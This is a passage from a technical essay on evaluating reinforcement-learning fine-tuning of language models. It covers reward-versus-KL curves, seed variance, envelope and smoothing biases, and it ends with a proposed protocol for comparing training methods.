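On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91, so the KL penalty preserved a wide range of solutions by keeping the model close to it. On MathIR, the same penalty kept slightly more diversity than replay but left the model far less able to solve the problems. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference policy, while replay can also preserve solutions the model discovers during training.

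Another option is to change the direction of the KL. Dymetman recommends minimizing KL(π_filt ‖ π), which penalizes a policy for losing right responses. KL(π ‖ π_filt) can't serve as the objective, because it is infinite for any model that sometimes gives a wrong answer. Dymetman cites 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues in which such alternatives improved both pass@1 and pass@k. In the three-token example, however, the policy that minimized KL(π_filt ‖ π) was right only 39% of the time. When a network can't represent the filtered policy, keeping all of that policy's variety can mean giving up most of the gain in accuracy.

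## Proposals for reporting whole curves instead of single scores

A final score can't show whether a method shifted the curve or moved further along it, so several groups have proposed reporting reward and KL together. The proposals differ mainly in what they compare a method's curve with.

### Who proposes what

Rafailov and colleagues argued in the DPO paper that reward has to be judged together with KL, but they reported both only for film reviews, where they knew the true reward. For summarization and dialogue, they reported win rates at different sampling temperatures, without KL.

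*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* describes a custom of plotting reward or win rate against KL. It's unclear how widely researchers follow it, since there seems to be no survey of how many papers report KL at all, but practice varies. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes a plot of validation reward against KL in its supplementary figures. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient during development but reports results for only one matched configuration.

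In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted reward and KL separately against training steps. Their new online algorithm gained reward faster than an older one, and its KL grew more slowly. This implies a higher curve of reward against KL, unless the older algorithm's reward had already peaked. If the new algorithm had reached both a higher reward and a higher KL, readers would have had to combine the two plots themselves to compare the algorithms.

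Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose comparing each method with the estimated ideal frontier, so that researchers can judge results "in absolute terms". A badly tuned baseline can make a new method look good, but it can't lower the frontier. They also suggest using the frontier to find the KL budget needed to reach a target reward. They left DPO out of their comparison because it has no explicit reward model, but researchers could still plot it by scoring its responses with a reward model.

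Their covariance formula also works when the measured reward differs from the optimized one. If w is the tilted policy's weight for the proxy reward, then

gold gain = Cov_ref(gold reward, w).

We can therefore estimate the gold curve for an ideal optimizer of the proxy before any training, by scoring the reference policy's responses with both the proxy and gold rewards. Like the frontier estimate, this estimate becomes unreliable at high KL.

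Other proposals use different axes or summaries. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, plots reward against entropy and fits a frontier to a family of related runs. It warns against comparing frontiers across tasks, because entropy scales differ between datasets. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is about releasing software gradually, summarizes a tradeoff curve by the range it covers relative to a baseline curve and by its average shortfall. On a reward-KL plot, a method whose curve covers 6 of the baseline's 12 nats would have a range of 0.5.

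### Checkpoints are not separate experiments

A curve with 20 checkpoints provides less evidence than 20 independent checkpoints would, because all 20 share the same random seed, which sets the order of the data and the sampled responses. If their deviations from the method's average curve have a correlation of 0.9, they provide only as much evidence as about 1.1 independent checkpoints, according to the formula used earlier for averaging reward models with correlated errors.

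Afrin and Shihab therefore treat the training seed as the unit of analysis. Resampling the test prompts shows how precisely a study measured the policies it trained, but not how much another training run would have differed. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a study of agents trained on long interactive tasks, scores based on four attempts at each of 168 tasks have a standard error of about 0.5 points from evaluation alone. One variant scored 1.8 points lower, about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, but the paper calls this gap only suggestive. That caution is sensible because the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

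The sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives some idea of how large that variation can be. Their safety results list one GRPO configuration twice, with largest gains of 2.104 and 1.909. This difference is about six times the gap between the best GRPO and PPO runs, so the sweep can't rank the two algorithms. The difference is much smaller than GRPO's 0.65 shortfall from the frontier. It may not be due to chance. Three other runs at the same learning rate gained 1.89 to 1.90, and an unlisted setting could have changed between the two groups of runs.

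On summarization, five GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained between 0.249 and 0.277, with a standard deviation of 0.011. If two methods truly differed by 0.011, a standard test would need about 17 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.022, it would need about six runs of each.

This problem arose in reinforcement learning before it arose in language models. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that seemed to come from different algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that comparing average scores from five runs per Atari game gives false positives more than half the time. If "positive" only means a higher average,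 a useless change would look beneficial about half the time with any number of runs. The result is a better argument for reporting intervals than for using a particular number of runs. When Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.

### How the upper envelope favors the method with more runs

Researchers often plot a method's upper envelope, the curve through its best result at each KL value. This keeps poor settings from lowering the curve, but it also favors runs that scored well by chance.

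Suppose two methods have the same true curve, and the measured reward of each run differs from it by normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The old method has four runs, so its envelope is on average 0.10 too high. The table shows the effect of giving the new method more runs.

| Runs of the new method | Average height of its envelope above the old one | Chance that its envelope is higher at a given KL |
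|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 24 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% |

If the methods are equally good, the new method, with 24 of the 28 runs, has a 24/28 chance of having the luckiest run and therefore the higher envelope. If a lucky run stays equally lucky throughout training, the new method will then seem better at every KL. Even if the noise were independent at five different KLs, the new method would have the higher envelope at all five 46% of the time.

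Comparing equal numbers of runs removes this bias. If one method has extra runs, we can repeatedly pick four of them at random and average the resulting envelopes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains models on random rewards, includes the number of seeds in its definition of maximum score and also shows the individual runs. It counts runs that finish above a threshold separately from runs that only reach it at some point. An envelope over checkpoints doesn't separate these cases, because it includes brief peaks.

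Averaging only the best runs can identify the better of two algorithms more reliably than averaging all of them. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) found this in a simulation of two algorithms in 20 environments, with ten seeds each and occasional faulty runs. This makes sense if the faults are unrelated to the algorithm. In the comparison of ABC with PPO, however, the collapses may have been part of how PPO behaves, so dropping them could hide a real advantage of ABC. Reporting the share of failed runs next to the curve of the successful ones would cover both cases.

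### Smoothing and fitted curves

Smoothing can create a gap between two methods that perform identically. Suppose both gain exactly √(2·KL) in reward, but one has evenly spaced measurements up to 8 nats and the other up to 16. We smooth both curves by averaging nearby points with Gaussian weights that have a standard deviation of 2 nats. At 8 nats both methods gain 4, but the smoothed curves show 3.56 for the first and 3.97 for the second. The first method has no points beyond 8 nats, so its average there includes lower rewards but no higher ones.

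*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* applied Gaussian smoothing to its reward-KL curves and concluded that they hardly differ. Smoothing can hide a real gap by averaging a short stretch where one method is better with the points around it. Plotting the raw points with the smoothed curve lets readers check for this.

A fitted polynomial can even show overoptimization that isn't there. A quadratic through the points of the same square-root curve at 0, 2 and 8 nats peaks at 7 nats. At 12 nats it gives a gain of 2.0, while the true gain is 4.9. Fitting in √KL avoids this error, but no fit is good evidence beyond the last measured point.

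The choice of checkpoint can also bias a comparison. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to write weather reports, uses the final checkpoints for its main comparisons even though some of its curves cross during training. A fixed rule like this prevents researchers from choosing the checkpoint that favors their method, but it can be unfair to a method that has passed its peak. Sun and colleagues instead chose checkpoints using one set of prompts and reported results on others.

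### A protocol for comparing two methods

The table combines the published recommendations with steps that follow from the problems above.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use the same reference policy, reward and prompts for every method. | Inference: changing any of them changes the frontier |
| Match the preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and judge queries, or report a separate comparison by cost. | Afrin and Shihab |
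| Try equally many settings for each method, then rerun the chosen ones with new seeds. | Inference from the envelope example |
| State the direction and estimator of KL, whether it is a total or an average per token, and the sampling temperature. | Inference from conflicting conventions |
| State what varies along the curve, and extend the curves until their KL ranges overlap. | Inference |
| Train several seeds and count each as one observation. | Afrin and Shihab |
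| Plot best-of-n and the estimated ideal frontier. | Monteiro Paes and colleagues |
| Measure quality with something other than the training reward. | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Give an interval for the difference in reward at KLs chosen in advance. | Inference |

The requirement to state what varies along a curve is easy to overlook. *LIRE* (2024) traced its reward-KL curves by changing the sampling temperature of trained models. This shows what one can get from a finished model, whereas varying the penalty coefficient shows what training can achieve.

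Best-of-n takes little extra compute, because it can reuse the responses drawn to estimate the frontier. Its KL has to be computed with the corrected estimator when responses are short. Best-of-n uses the reward model on every test prompt, so a trained policy that falls below it isn't necessarily poor.

Computing the interval requires a separate curve for each method and seed. For each seed, the experimenter trains both methods at several penalty coefficients, draws straight lines between neighboring final policies to estimate the reward at, say, 8 nats, and subtracts the old method's reward from the new one's. Suppose five seeds give differences of 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, −0.02 and 0.10. The average is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.037. With five seeds, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so it runs from −0.01 to 0.19. The new method earns more reward on four of the five seeds,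 but the interval includes zero, so a tie is still possible. Testing at three KLs instead of one would require wider intervals, with a multiplier of about 4.0.

### Objections

The protocol requires a lot of computing time. One training run in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* took about five hours on four A100 processors, for a model with one billion parameters. Two methods, five penalty coefficients and five seeds would take 1,000 processor-hours, not counting tuning. The researchers said they didn't have the resources for many repeats, and Sun and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter models only once per method.

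Running the full protocol on small models and a reduced version on large ones would lower the cost. Measuring a finished model's KL takes only a few hundred responses, so even a study with one large run can report it. But results on small models don't always hold for larger ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clear gap between two families of offline losses at eight billion parameters and almost none at three billion.

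A second difficulty is that nobody has a true gold reward outside artificial experiments. Like Gao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues propose a large reward model as a substitute judge. Theirs had 340 billion parameters. An eight-billion-parameter model trained online against this judge won 78.6% of comparisons with the starting model, but only 57.3% when trained against a reward model learned from the judge's preferences. The learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell, so a plot of the learned reward alone would have been misleading.

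An artificial judge can show how well a method copes with an imperfect proxy, but not whether people like the result. When the judge is a language model, the wording of its prompt can decide which method wins. In the direct comparison where people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time with one prompt and 54% with another that also asked about conciseness. Papers should therefore publish the judge's prompt. Human ratings at two or three KL values would also help check the rest of the curve.

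Reporting a single configuration can also be reasonable, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The paper leaves out its other runs because they changed the training conditions, and it aimed to compare reward judges under fixed ones. But equal penalty coefficients don't guarantee equal KLs, especially when the judges' scores have different spreads. Reporting each model's measured KL would show whether the comparison was as well matched as it seems.

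People choosing between two finished models care about how good each one is, so tests on the tasks they need are more useful to them than a reward-KL plot. The plot matters more for a claim that one training method is better than another, because others will apply the method to new models and rewards.
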